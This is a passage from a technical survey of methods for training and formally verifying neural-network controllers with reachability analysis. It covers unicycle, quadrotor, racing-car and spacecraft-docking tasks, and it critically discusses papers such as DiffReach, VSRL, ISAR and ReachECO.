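As printed, the first row would reward the unicycle for hitting obstacles and staying out of the goal. The weights are probably misprinted. Swapping the two numbers in the first row gives −15 for the goal and +20 for obstacles, which agrees with the goal weight in the second row and the obstacle weight in the third. The third row's goal weight would then be missing its minus sign. Anyone repeating the experiments should check the signs in the published code. The reported proofs don't depend on these signs, because the final check uses only the boxes.

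### Avoiding two obstacles with a unicycle

The unicycle has a position (x, y) and a heading, and the policy chooses its speed and turn rate at each step. The unicycle starts near (0, 1), with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each state variable, and must reach a goal centred at (7, 7) while avoiding obstacles centred at (2, 4) and (8, 2). Chaudhury and colleagues compare three ways of training a policy for this task.

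The baseline is the numerical-gradient method of Wang and colleagues. Chaudhury and colleagues successfully reproduced it on two of its original examples, a cruise controller and a Van der Pol oscillator (a standard nonlinear test system). On the oscillator, the baseline took 187.60 seconds to train, while their own method took 44.52 seconds. On the unicycle, the baseline did not perform well with either a network or a simpler policy, and the trained network was very sensitive to the starting state. The comparison is not exact because the baseline used a slightly different loss.

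Next, they trained an affine policy with the CROWN-based loss. Each of its two outputs is a weighted sum of the three state variables plus a constant, for a total of eight parameters. The sampled trajectories avoid both obstacles and reach the goal, but then continue past it. The check fails because the boxes overlap an obstacle. CROWN bounds an affine policy exactly because it has no activation functions, so the looseness of the boxes must come from the unicycle's equations of motion, which multiply the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading, and from putting a new box around the result at each step. A verifier that uses more computation might prove this policy safe, or might find a collision that the samples missed.

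The network policy passed verification because none of the 24 boxes touches an obstacle. Under the unicycle model, this proves that no starting state in the original box leads to a collision at any of the 24 steps. The policy has three hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 ReLU neurons. Chaudhury and colleagues trained it for 20,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.0001, a goal weight of 8 and a volume weight of 0.5. Each epoch has 24 steps, so training required 480,000 one-step CROWN calculations.

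As in the ACAS Xu analysis, the proof covers only the time steps, not the motion between them. The unicycle starts about 9.2 units from the goal, so it has to cover almost 0.4 units per step on average. Between two steps, it could in principle cut across a corner of one of the obstacles, which are one unit wide. Chaudhury and colleagues write that the system reaches the goal in 24 steps, but they do not say whether the last box lies wholly inside the goal, which a proof for every start would require.

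### Tighter boxes for almost the same behaviour

Chaudhury and colleagues checked whether a policy might pass simply because training made it safer, which would make the volume loss unnecessary. They trained two unicycle policies for a new start and goal, one with a volume weight of 4 and the other with 0.05. Samples from the two closed loops look almost identical, which suggests that the true reachable sets are too, but CROWN's boxes are much smaller for the policy with the higher weight.

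This comparison is the best evidence for the method, because it separates how a policy behaves from how easy it is to verify. Two networks can steer a vehicle in nearly the same way, yet CROWN's bounds can be much looser for one than for the other. Chaudhury and colleagues argue that getting similarly tight bounds for the other policy would require far more computation, through branch and bound or a calculation over many steps at once. They didn't measure how much more, and they show the difference in box size only in a plot.

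### An invariant set larger than the goal

A reach-avoid proof over 24 steps doesn't cover later steps. In many runs without the invariance loss, the boxes kept growing or moved past the goal, even where samples suggested that the unicycle would stay nearby. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore trained another policy with an invariance loss, weighted at 100 and applied from step 22 of 40. The starting positions filled a box from 0 to 1 in x and from 9 to 10 in y, with headings between 0 and 30 degrees. The goal was a square of side 1 centred at (12, 0).

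The loss levelled off after 16,400 epochs. The box at step 23 then lay inside the box at step 22, so the box at step 22 is an invariant set.

This set runs from 8.417 to 13.911 in x and from −0.553 to 0.458 in y. It is about 5.5 units long, while the goal is only one unit long, from x = 11.5 to 12.5. The proof therefore guarantees that the unicycle will stay in a long strip around the goal, but not in the goal itself. The strip is far from both obstacles, which are centred at (8, 8) and (4, 4), so if the boxes for the first 22 steps also miss the obstacles, the unicycle avoids them at every step. Chaudhury and colleagues report the invariance but don't state whether those earlier boxes miss the obstacles in this run.

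Earlier work used semidefinite programming, which requires more computation than CROWN, to look for the largest invariant set of an already trained policy. Here, training shapes the policy so that CROWN alone can find an invariant set, though not necessarily the largest or most useful one.

### A quadrotor with six state variables

The last experiment uses a larger system, a quadrotor model with three position and three velocity variables. The policy chooses an acceleration in each direction. Drag and a weak coupling between the directions make the model nonlinear. Each position coordinate starts anywhere between 0 and 1, and each velocity between −0.5 and 0.5. The goal is at (3, 3, 3), with one spherical obstacle of radius 0.5 on the way and another of radius 0.3 near the goal. The flight lasts eight seconds, divided into 20 steps of 0.4 seconds.

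The ordinary overlap loss is zero until a box touches an obstacle, so this experiment uses two other penalties. Both depend on the point of the box nearest to the obstacle's centre. The first, with a weight of 500, is the square of how far that point lies inside the obstacle. The second, with a weight of 100, is the same quantity computed for an obstacle that extends one unit further out. The loss also includes a small penalty on velocity.

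After 3,000 epochs of training a network with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons, none of the boxes touched an obstacle over the 20 steps. This proves that the policy avoids the obstacles from every start in the starting box, without splitting the box, a fairly strong result for six dimensions. The sampled trajectories move towards the goal, but Chaudhury and colleagues don't claim to prove that all starts reach it, and they didn't train this policy for invariance. They expect policies trained this way to need less splitting in general, and leave testing that to future work.

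### When training ends with a failed check

All of these losses are soft penalties, so training can trade one objective against another. For the quadrotor, the centre of the second obstacle is one unit from the goal, and the enlarged obstacle has a radius of 1.3, so the goal lies in the penalised zone. For a single point on the line through both centres, the goal loss is 50 times the distance from the goal, and the proximity penalty is 100 times the square of the depth inside the zone. The depth at the goal is 0.3, and the sum of the two losses is lowest 0.05 units short of the goal. This offset is harmless, but if the goal's weight were high enough, the same trade-off could leave a box slightly inside an obstacle.

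A low loss therefore does not guarantee that the policy is safe; only a successful check of the final weights does. If that check fails, the policy may still be safe, but this has not been proven. As with any other policy, the next step is to search for a counterexample and, if none is found, to try tighter bounds. Chaudhury and colleagues suggest two changes to the training: computing bounds over several steps at once, and training different policies for different parts of the starting set. If no policy passes, a backup controller is another option.

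It is hard to say how often this will be necessary, because Chaudhury and colleagues show one successful network for each task and don't report success rates over repeated runs from different random initial weights. Reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs, and this method's results probably do too. They also give no verification times for the unicycle or the quadrotor, and they didn't test a run-time monitor, although fast checks during operation are one of their main reasons for training policies this way.

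### DiffReach: larger systems and longer horizons

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, take the idea further with a tool called DiffReach. It runs many reachability calculations at once on a graphics processor. Instead of reducing each set to a box, it describes the state as

c + Az + I,

where c is a constant, z stands for the uncertain starting state and elapsed time, A is a matrix and I is a box that absorbs all remaining error. The linear part Az preserves some of the dependence between state variables that a plain box would lose. For continuous-time systems, DiffReach bounds the motion between control updates as well, so an obstacle cannot slip between two steps.

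Shen and Chou train both controllers and neural models of the system's dynamics. They add a penalty on the computed sets to an ordinary loss for tracking or prediction error. For one trajectory, the penalty is log(1 + V), where V sums the sets' widths over all steps and state variables. Unlike volume, a sum of widths does not reward long, thin sets, and the logarithm keeps a few enormous sets from dominating the gradient. Since long horizons can make the sets explode early in training, the algorithm begins with single steps and gradually lengthens the horizon. It also gradually reduces the starting uncertainty during training.

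The method called certified training does not certify anything by itself, because its penalty favors small sets and doesn't depend on any obstacle. DiffReach provides a sound set for whatever network the training produces, and a separate check can compare that set with the specification.

Shen and Chou tested the penalty on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, using 1,000 random starting sets for each. Networks trained with the penalty had much smaller reachable sets than networks trained without it, and their tracking or prediction error was only slightly worse. To estimate how loose the reachable sets still were, they simulated 64 states from each starting set and drew a box around the results. The reachable sets of the networks trained with the penalty were much closer to this box than those of the other networks.

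As in Sidrane and Tumova's comparison, the sampled box is too small, possibly by a lot with so few samples. If the 64 starts are drawn uniformly at random from a 12-dimensional box, the smallest box containing them has on average about 69 percent of the full volume, even before the system moves.

DiffReach also scales well with the number of state variables. Shen and Chou applied it to a swarm of six quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, in which a spring-like force pulls each quadrotor towards the centre. Over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds, the computed sets were on average 1.37 times as large in the position variables as the range of 100,000 samples. The calculation took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. This experiment measured the speed and tightness of the bounds and doesn't show that certified training works for a swarm.

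The structure of the system seems to matter more than its size. For a ten-joint robot arm with 40 state variables, the computed range of the arm's tip was 1.8 times the sampled range in one direction and 2.0 times in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 parts reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

Long horizons remain a problem. Shen and Chou extended the quadrotor calculations to five times the original horizon and compared the computed volumes with dense samples. The table gives the median ratio. Its last column uses eight splits in roll, pitch and yaw, the three angles that describe the quadrotor's orientation.

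| Horizon | Learned model, discrete time | Controller, continuous time | Controller with splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.62 | 6.24 |

These medians leave out trajectories whose computed sets became infinitely large, which were 42 percent of the controller's trajectories without splitting and 24 percent with it. An infinite set contains every unsafe state, so it is useless for verification. Leaving these trajectories out makes the controller look easier to verify than it is. It probably also explains why splitting seems to make the result worse at twice the horizon. Splitting keeps the sets finite for some difficult trajectories, and their large sets then count toward the median. Training for small sets over a short horizon evidently does not ensure useful sets over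 a longer one.

### Planning with reachable sets while the robot moves

Chaudhury and colleagues left fast run-time checks untested, and DiffReach comes closer to such a test. Shen and Chou use it in model predictive control, where a robot repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again. For each candidate plan, DiffReach computes the states that the system could reach given the uncertainty about its current state. The planner then chooses the candidate with the lowest total of

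task cost + C × max(0, −G),

summed over the planning horizon. G is at least zero when the reachable set meets the safety requirement and negative when it doesn't, and the constant C sets the strength of the penalty.

Shen and Chou first state the requirement as a hard constraint, G ≥ 0, but this formula turns it into another soft penalty. Suppose C is 10. A safe plan with a task cost of 5 scores 5, while a plan with a task cost of 3 and a violation of 0.1 scores 4, so the planner chooses the unsafe one. A larger C makes this less likely, but if every candidate violates the requirement, the planner will still return one of them. An extra test could reject any chosen plan with a negative G, and it would take little computation because the reachable set is already available. The robot would then need a fallback, such as a backup controller.

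In simulation, the planner with reachable sets and certified networks had the highest success rates under large disturbances. An ordinary planner with ordinary networks did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failure on the pushing task, the ordinary planner placed the pusher too close to the object, accidentally touched it and could not recover. With small disturbances or none, the methods performed about equally well. Shen and Chou also ran the planner on a real Kuka robot arm at about 10 plans per second, or 5 when it also refined the best plan. They describe this hardware test as qualitative, so it shows that the planner runs fast enough for the task but doesn't measure the robot's reliability.

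The safety claim is also limited because the reachable sets describe the learned model of the dynamics, and the real object may end up outside them. Shen and Chou acknowledge this and suggest enlarging the sets by a measured bound on the model's error. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, could derive this bound from held-out data. The guarantee would then usually hold with a stated probability.

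When the penalty on set size applies to the model, it may train the model to underestimate how fast errors grow. Shrinking the reachable sets by changing the controller can make the real system more predictable, but changing the model has no effect on the real system. If real errors grow by 20 percent per step and the model predicts 10 percent, the predicted range after ten steps is only 42 percent as wide as the real one. The prediction loss discourages this, and in Shen and Chou's visual comparisons the real trajectories lay close to the certified sets. That is reassuring for the tasks they tested, but it is evidence from samples, not a proof.

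### Whether training needs sound bounds

Both methods compute sound bounds throughout training, which takes much of the computing time. Rober argues that this is unnecessary because the finished policy has to pass a sound check anyway, so an error in the bounds during training can produce a bad policy but not a false proof. He proposes "pseudo reachability", which uses simulations to guide an approximate reachable set that may miss some trajectories. In an early example, it took 0.33 seconds, compared with 31.80 seconds for a sound symbolic calculation, and the two results looked similar.

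The argument is valid because the proof doesn't depend on how training found the weights. Chaudhury and colleagues' algorithm does benefit from sound bounds, since the boxes from the last iteration can serve as the proof if the weights don't change afterwards. But this saves only one final calculation, a small saving compared with thousands of training iterations.

The harder problem is that a policy trained on approximate sets may fail the sound check. In the one-dimensional example, simulating the two extreme starts gives the exact range of x₁, and training on that range would stop at k = 0.44. The resulting policy is safe, and it passes a final check that tracks how u depends on x₀. It fails a check that uses interval arithmetic, which gives an upper end of 0.848. Simulations don't have the looseness of interval arithmetic, so training on them never penalised it.

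This can happen with real networks. The policies trained with the two volume weights had nearly the same sampled trajectories but very different CROWN bounds, so a training loss based only on simulated trajectories would have been nearly equal for both. Approximate sets are therefore a reasonable choice if the final verifier is tight and there is enough time to run it. For a policy that CROWN can verify quickly, the training loss has to reflect CROWN's looseness, using either CROWN itself or a faster imitation of it.

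Rober's proposal, from August 2025, gives the timing comparison but no results for policies trained with pseudo reachability, so it is still unknown how often those policies pass the final check. The argument also doesn't apply to monitoring during operation. A monitor's output determines whether the system acts, and no later check would catch a mistake, so the monitor's bounds must be sound.

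## Proving safety for fewer steps or fewer starting states: driving and drone tasks

A policy that fails its full specification may still satisfy a weaker one that covers fewer steps or fewer starting states. Covering more steps can mean covering fewer starting states. Suppose a closed loop multiplies the state by 1.1 at every step, the state must never exceed 1, and it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Every starting state is safe for two steps, 52 percent of the starting range is safe for seven, and none of it is safe for 17.

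The verified horizon is the largest number of steps for which a verifier proves every starting state safe. In this example it is 2. Researchers can also fix the number of steps K and report coverage, the share of the starting set that the verifier proves safe for all K steps. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) report both numbers for their training method, VSRL, and for six earlier safe reinforcement learning methods.

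The five tasks are lane following, driving among moving obstacles, flying a quadrotor in a vertical plane among fixed obstacles, doing the same among moving obstacles, and flying a quadrotor in three dimensions among fixed obstacles. In each task, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. Several steps of the closed loop then form one deep ReLU network, whose outputs α,β-CROWN can bound.

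### Lengthening the horizon in stages

Like Shen and Chou's training method, VSRL starts with a short horizon and gradually lengthens it, which is called a curriculum. The method begins with a policy that ordinary safe reinforcement learning has already trained, and it splits the starting set into a grid of cells. It then works through the horizon in phases:

1. In phase k, bound the state at step k from every cell, and collect the cells whose bounds touch the unsafe region.
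2. Train the policy on those cells and on the cells in a buffer, which is empty at first. Repeat until no bounds touch the unsafe region or the attempts run out.
3. Add to the buffer every cell whose bounds at step k come within a small distance ε of the unsafe region, together with the number k. Then move on to the next phase.

The buffer of near misses from earlier phases is necessary because phase k checks only step k. A drone that learns to be clear of an obstacle at step 30 might do so by taking a path that is unsafe at step 20, which an earlier phase had made safe. Training on the buffer discourages this but doesn't rule it out, since a cell that was comfortably safe at step 20 never enters the buffer, and later updates could still make it unsafe. A phase can also run out of attempts before all its cells pass. The trained policy therefore needs a complete check over all K steps.

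The training loss adds a penalty on the differentiable bounds to the usual reinforcement learning loss. For an obstacle between a and b and a computed range from lo to hi, the penalty is

max(hi − a, 0) × max(b − lo, 0).

It is zero if the range misses the obstacle. With an obstacle from 0.4 to 0.6 and a range from 0.2 to 0.5, it is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. Wu and colleagues weight the penalty by

λ = min(λ_max, r × reinforcement learning loss / bound penalty),

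where r is a constant. Below the cap λ_max, the weighted penalty is always r times the reinforcement learning loss, so the last small overlaps still influence the policy.

### Reusing the bounds from earlier steps

Computing gradients through 50 copies of the policy and the plant can exceed a GPU's memory. VSRL therefore splits the horizon into intervals, starts each interval from the box at the end of the previous one, and sends gradients back only through the last interval. Wu and colleagues call this incremental verification. The boxes are still sound but may be looser. Wu and colleagues expect them to be fairly tight but don't measure how much looser they are.

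For 20 training epochs on a single cell in lane following, incremental verification took 9.4 seconds at five steps, compared with 9.6 seconds for a calculation over the whole horizon. At 20 steps, it took 24.8 seconds, compared with 185.5. For the three-dimensional quadrotor at eight steps, it cut the time from 403.6 seconds to 49.9.

Another reason the intervals cover several steps at once is that looking ahead makes training less likely to get stuck. Suppose training extends the horizon by one step at a time, and the drone is safe at step k but flying straight at an obstacle. It hits the obstacle at step k + 1, and small changes to the policy can't turn it in time.

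### A table of controllers

If the complete check still fails for some cells, VSRL keeps the policy for the cells that passed and trains other policies for the rest. It groups the failed cells by the constraints they violate. With two obstacles, for example, one group may hit the first obstacle, another the second, and a third both. For each group, VSRL fine-tunes a copy of the policy and verifies the copy on that group. It stores the cells that pass in a table with their policy, then repeats the procedure on the remaining cells.

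When the system starts, it looks up its cell in the table and uses the matching controller for the whole run. Adding a controller for new cells doesn't affect the old cells, because their entries do not change. The lookup requires an accurate measurement of the starting state, since a small error near the border between two cells could select a controller that has not been proven safe from the true starting state.

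| Task | VSRL: verified horizon | Best other method: verified horizon | VSRL controllers | Coverage with one controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 1 | 100% |
| Driving, moving obstacles | 50 | 13 | 2 | 99.0% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 4 | 97.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 2 | 96.9% |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 15 | 4 | not given | 74.7% |

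The table of controllers matters most for the three-dimensional quadrotor, where a single controller left a quarter of the cells unproved. In the other tasks, the table mainly allowed the last few percent of cells to be proved.

The procedure may never finish. If a car starts so close to an obstacle that no action can prevent a crash, every new controller will fail on the cell containing that starting state. Even where a safe controller exists, training may not find one that α,β-CROWN can verify. But an engineer can stop the procedure at any time, and the proofs for cells already in the table remain valid.

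### What the other policies still guarantee

The six earlier methods did not train for verification, and none of their policies passed for all cells at the target horizon of 80, 50 or 15 steps. Wu and colleagues also simulated ten million random starts for each policy. They truncated the success percentages instead of rounding them, so a value of 99.9 means that at least one sampled start failed. Every policy from the earlier methods scored below 100 at the target horizon, so they all violate the full specification. A better verifier could increase their coverage but could not prove the full specification.

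| Task and method | Verified horizon, all cells | Target horizon | Coverage at target | Sampled starts safe at target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following, RESPO | 7 | 80 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Driving, RESPO | 9 | 50 | 74.5% | 89.6% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles, CAP | 3 | 50 | 0.0% | 99.5% |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles, RESPO | 14 | 50 | 60.4% | 99.9% |
| 3D quadrotor, CAP | 4 | 15 | 0.0% | 63.6% |
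| 3D quadrotor, MBPPO | 1 | 15 | 41.1% | 75.4% |

In lane following, the RESPO policy is proven safe for seven steps from all cells of starting states, or for 80 steps from 99.8 percent of them. The 80-step proof is much more useful if the operator can keep the car from starting in the remaining cells. Otherwise, only the seven-step proof covers every case. The percentages count cells, which may differ in size, so 99.8 percent of the cells may not be 99.8 percent of the volume.

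The CAP policy for the two-dimensional quadrotor did nearly as well in simulation, staying safe from 99.5 percent of the sampled starts, but α,β-CROWN could not verify any cell for 50 steps. The only remaining guarantee is a proof of safety for three steps, or 0.06 seconds in this model. Loose bounds probably explain the failure for most cells, since collisions were so rare in the samples. A tighter verifier might prove safety for 50 steps from a large part of the starting set.

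The methods in the last two rows rank differently on verified horizon and coverage, so a comparison needs both. CAP has the longer verified horizon, four steps against one, but MBPPO is proven safe for 15 steps from 41.1 percent of the cells and CAP from none of them. In tasks with a known horizon, coverage at that horizon is usually more informative than the verified horizon.

### The cost in reward, and what happens after step K

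VSRL earned about as much reward as the other methods in most tasks, but not in lane following.

| Task | VSRL reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 214 ± 5 | 383 ± 7 |
| Driving, moving obstacles | 401 ± 4 | 393 ± 35 |
| 2D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 401 ± 20 | 411 ± 25 |
| 2D quadrotor, moving obstacles | 364 ± 4 | 374 ± 6 |
| 3D quadrotor, fixed obstacles | 122 ± 14 | 145 ± 12 |

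In lane following, the VSRL car gets 44 percent less reward than the RESPO car. The reward at each step is e^(−d), where d is the distance from the target state, a car in the middle of the lane with the right heading and speed. If the total is a plain sum over the 500 steps of an episode, the VSRL car averages about 0.43 per step and the RESPO car 0.77. At a constant distance, these values correspond to d = 0.85 and d = 0.27. The VSRL car is proven safe for 80 steps from every start, but it follows the lane considerably worse. Wu and colleagues note the drop but don't explain it. The policies they compare it with violated the limits in fewer than one in a thousand sampled starts, so whether the proof is worth the lost reward depends on how bad a violation would be.

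The proofs cover only the first part of each episode. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps are one second of a ten-second flight and 15 steps are 0.3 seconds. The moving obstacles take 500 steps to complete their paths, and in the first 50 none of them travels much more than its own width.

Wu and colleagues found no violations when they simulated all 500 steps from ten million starts, which is good evidence that VSRL's policies remain safe for longer than the proofs cover. But safety up to step K does not reliably predict later safety. For example, the MBPPO policy for the two-dimensional quadrotor with fixed obstacles was safe for 50 steps from 99.9 percent of sampled starts, but for 500 steps from only 84.5 percent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that proving safety over a finite horizon gives a clearly weaker guarantee than finding an invariant set, but argue that it is more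 practical.

The proofs also apply to the ReLU network that replaces the plant, and these networks have only two layers of six to 16 neurons. Wu and colleagues give no bound on the difference between the network and the equations of motion, so a collision in the original model is possible even within the first K steps. Adding a proved error limit to each box would extend the proofs to the original model but would probably shorten the verified horizons.

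### Repairing one controller without breaking what works

With a table of controllers, the successful starts keep their original policy, so they still succeed. Repairing a single network is harder, because changing its weights for one group of starts may change its behaviour everywhere. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) give the example of a healthcare robot that has to reach a patient's bed in time. It succeeds from everywhere except the kitchen, where it loiters. Ordinary fine-tuning on kitchen starts might fix those but make the robot fail from the living room.

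Lu and colleagues treat repair as an optimisation problem in which the repaired controller must succeed from every starting state where the original did, and should succeed from as many others as possible. This problem always has a solution, because the original controller already satisfies the constraint. Repair methods that require success from all starting states have no such guarantee, since for some systems there may be no single controller that achieves it.

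To make the problem tractable, Lu and colleagues divide the starting set into regions and use two tests:

- A region needs protection if a sound but incomplete verifier, such as the tool Verisig, proves that all its starts succeed.
- A region needs repair if at least one sampled start in it fails.

A region falls into neither group when all its samples succeed but the bounds are too loose to prove it safe. This formulation does not protect such a region, so a repair could make the policy fail from starting states where it used to succeed. A tighter verifier leaves fewer such regions.

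The ISAR algorithm repairs the failed regions one at a time by simulated annealing. It randomly changes all the network's weights and keeps the change if the result improves. If the result is worse by d, it keeps the change with probability exp(−d/τ). The temperature τ falls over time, so the search explores widely at first and later accepts fewer changes that make the result worse. ISAR scores each trajectory by the margin by which it meets or misses its specification. It also adds a barrier to the objective to keep the search away from weights that would violate the specification in a protected region. Afterwards, the verifier checks the regions again.

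In the tests, regions that had passed verification before the repair also passed afterwards. ISAR repaired 81.4 percent of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle but only 23.5 percent for Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must build momentum to climb a hill. During the search, a region counts as repaired when all its sampled starting states succeed. Other starting states in the region could still fail, so the guarantee should cover only regions that pass the final verification.

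### Patching single actions

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) criticise repair by fine-tuning more generally, because it isn't guaranteed to make progress or stop, and because most such methods use the verifier only after the repair. Their own method, ReachECO, derives its repair instructions directly from the failed reachability calculation.

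ReachECO requires a controller that outputs one constant action in each cell of the state space, as the rounded ACAS Xu system does. Kresse and colleagues use a type of network that can be trained by gradient descent and written exactly as a circuit of small lookup tables. A patch can then change the action in one cell without changing the controller's output in any other cell.

The difficulty is finding the right cell, because the mistake may come several steps before the collision. Consider a car that is 12 units from a wall and moves at speed 4. At each step it either keeps its speed or brakes by 1, and then it moves forward by its new speed. The faulty policy never brakes, so the distance falls to 8, then to 4, then to 0. ReachECO would proceed roughly as follows:

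1. The check fails at distance 4. Braking there leaves the car at distance 1 with speed 3, which avoids the wall for one step.
2. The check then fails at distance 1, where neither action avoids the wall. ReachECO records this state as lost and goes back a step.
3. At distance 4, one action leads into the wall and the other into the lost state. This state is lost too, and ReachECO goes back again.
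4. At distance 8, braking leads to distance 5 with speed 3, and further braking stops the car at distance 2. The patch therefore has to start at distance 8.

With each step back, ReachECO requires a safe continuation one step longer, so the repair extends past the original failure. A repair that considers only the next step would have stopped after the first step back and left the car unable to avoid failing later.

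For real systems, the search works with boxes of states, and an action must be safe for every box that could follow. Repairs can conflict if two failures require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO looks for one set of patches that satisfies all the requirements. After a patch, it must repeat the reachability calculation from the earliest step that the change affects, because the patch can redirect any trajectory that passes through the cell, including one that was safe before.

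If ReachECO succeeds, the repaired controller is proved safe over the chosen horizon, or for all time if the reachable sets stop growing. The proof also covers the motion between control updates. Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates, unlike VSRL's. They also prove that, with an exhaustive search, it finds a repair whenever one exists within the verifier's over-approximation. If it finds no repair, it returns "unknown", which may mean that no safe controller exists or only that the boxes are too large. They report successful repairs on three benchmarks: cruise control, docking in two dimensions and a car moving in two dimensions.

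ISAR works on ordinary networks and is designed to certify part of the starting set, then extend that part where possible. ReachECO is designed to certify the entire set, so its proof is stronger when it succeeds, but it requires a special type of controller.

### A verified racing car in a real hallway

All of these guarantees hold for a model of the system. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested how well such proofs match real driving. They used F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, in a hallway with right-angled turns. The controller received distances from a LiDAR (a laser sensor) and chose a steering angle ten times a second. The car drove at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

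The specification required the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide range, to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough for one turn. Ivanov and colleagues modelled the car's motion and calculated where each laser ray would hit a wall. They used 21 to 61 of the scanner's 1,081 rays and trained the networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor TD3.

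Verisig checked the starting range in pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, and in pieces of 0.2 or 0.1 centimetres if that failed. It proved ten of the twelve controllers with 21 rays safe from the whole range. For one controller with 41 rays, it completed 98 of 100 pieces before time ran out, so that controller's guarantee covers only part of the range. It could not verify the other 41-ray controller or either controller with 61 rays. Analysing the network took only about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the rest was spent on the model of the car and its sensor, because a ray near a corner could hit either of two walls and Verisig had to follow both possibilities.

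Ivanov and colleagues then drove each of the twelve 21-ray controllers in the real hallway, ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway unmodified. The next table groups the results by verification outcome.

| Verification outcome | Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
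| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers avoided a crash in 90 of 100 runs. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving in this setting, but the two unverified controllers did just as well, avoiding a crash in 19 of 20 runs. The model was fairly realistic, since controllers that were safe in it were usually safe in the hallway. However, the experiment doesn't establish that verification distinguishes safe controllers from unsafe ones, and two unverified controllers would hardly be enough to do so. The hallway test was also easier to pass than the specification, because a run counted as safe if the car didn't touch a wall, even if it came closer than 0.3 metres.

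With a correct proof and an exact model, the verified controllers would never have crashed. Their ten crashes came from LiDAR faults. When a laser ray reflects off a shiny surface, it doesn't return to the sensor, and the car gets the same reading as if there were no wall. Covering the surfaces reduced these faults but did not eliminate them. In the unmodified hallway, several rays often failed at once, and the verified controllers crashed in 36 of 100 runs.

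Controllers that were easier to verify completed 74 percent of their runs in the unmodified hallway without a crash, compared with 40 percent for the others. This might be because a network that reacts less sharply to its inputs is both easier to bound and less affected by a wrong distance reading. The training algorithm could explain the difference equally well, since six of the seven easier-to-verify controllers were trained with TD3, and the seventh, which used DDPG, completed only two of its ten runs.

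Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. Four verified controllers then avoided the walls in 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of simulated runs. In the unmodified hallway, the same four had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs, so their ranking was nearly the same in both settings.

Since the faults are predictable, engineers could include them in the model and verify the controller again. However, Ivanov and colleagues tried and failed to train a controller that tolerates them, because a missing ray changes the measured distance so much. Verification would also be harder, since five missing rays out of 21 allow 20,349 combinations in a single scan, and Verisig already needed more than an hour for each half-centimetre of starting positions even without faults.

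## Proving safety inside a certified region: spacecraft docking

The proofs for the driving and drone tasks end after a fixed number of steps, partly because every extra step adds another copy of the closed loop to the calculation. A certificate instead assigns a number to every state, and if that number falls at every step, checking one step from every relevant state can cover an unlimited time. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) tried several kinds of proof on a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another one, and only certificates proved that it docks safely.

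### The docking task

The deputy spacecraft has to reach the chief, which stays at the origin of a two-dimensional coordinate system. The deputy's state is its position (x, y) and its velocity. The deputy has a mass of 12 kilograms, and the policy chooses a thrust of up to 1 newton in either direction along each axis. The deputy has docked when x and y are both between -0.35 and 0.35 metres. Until then, its speed in metres per second must not exceed 0.2 plus 0.002054 times its distance from the chief in metres. At ten metres, the limit is about 0.22 metres per second.

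This reach-avoid specification has no time limit. In simulation, even the fastest policies took about 50 steps on average to dock, which Mandal and colleagues considered too many for a single calculation.

An early policy with 256 neurons in each of its two hidden layers was slow to verify, and from some starting points it flew away from the chief for many steps before turning round. Mandal and colleagues therefore cut each layer to 20 neurons and changed the training reward to favour direct approaches. They also narrowed the task before verification by reducing the largest starting distance in training from 150 metres to 5.

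### Reachability attempts that gave no guarantee

Mandal and colleagues first computed reachable sets forwards from the starting states, hoping that one would eventually fit inside the docking region, but they found no such sequence of sets. Working backwards from the docking region also failed, because it was hard to find large enough sets of states that all lead into the previous set.

They also divided the state space into a grid of cells and built a graph with an arrow from one cell to another if at least one state in the first could reach the second in one step. If the graph had no cycles and no arrows leaving the grid, every trajectory would have to end in the docking region. But the graph contained cycles even after they made the cells smaller, and every cell had a path out of the grid.

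These paths do not show that the spacecraft misses the chief, because a path through the graph can combine moves that no single trajectory makes. The arrow into a cell and the arrow out of it may belong to different states. For example, in the one-dimensional system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t), a state at 2 moves to 1.8, so the cell from 1 to 2 has an arrow to itself. The graph therefore contains a path that stays in the cell forever, although every trajectory leaves within seven steps.

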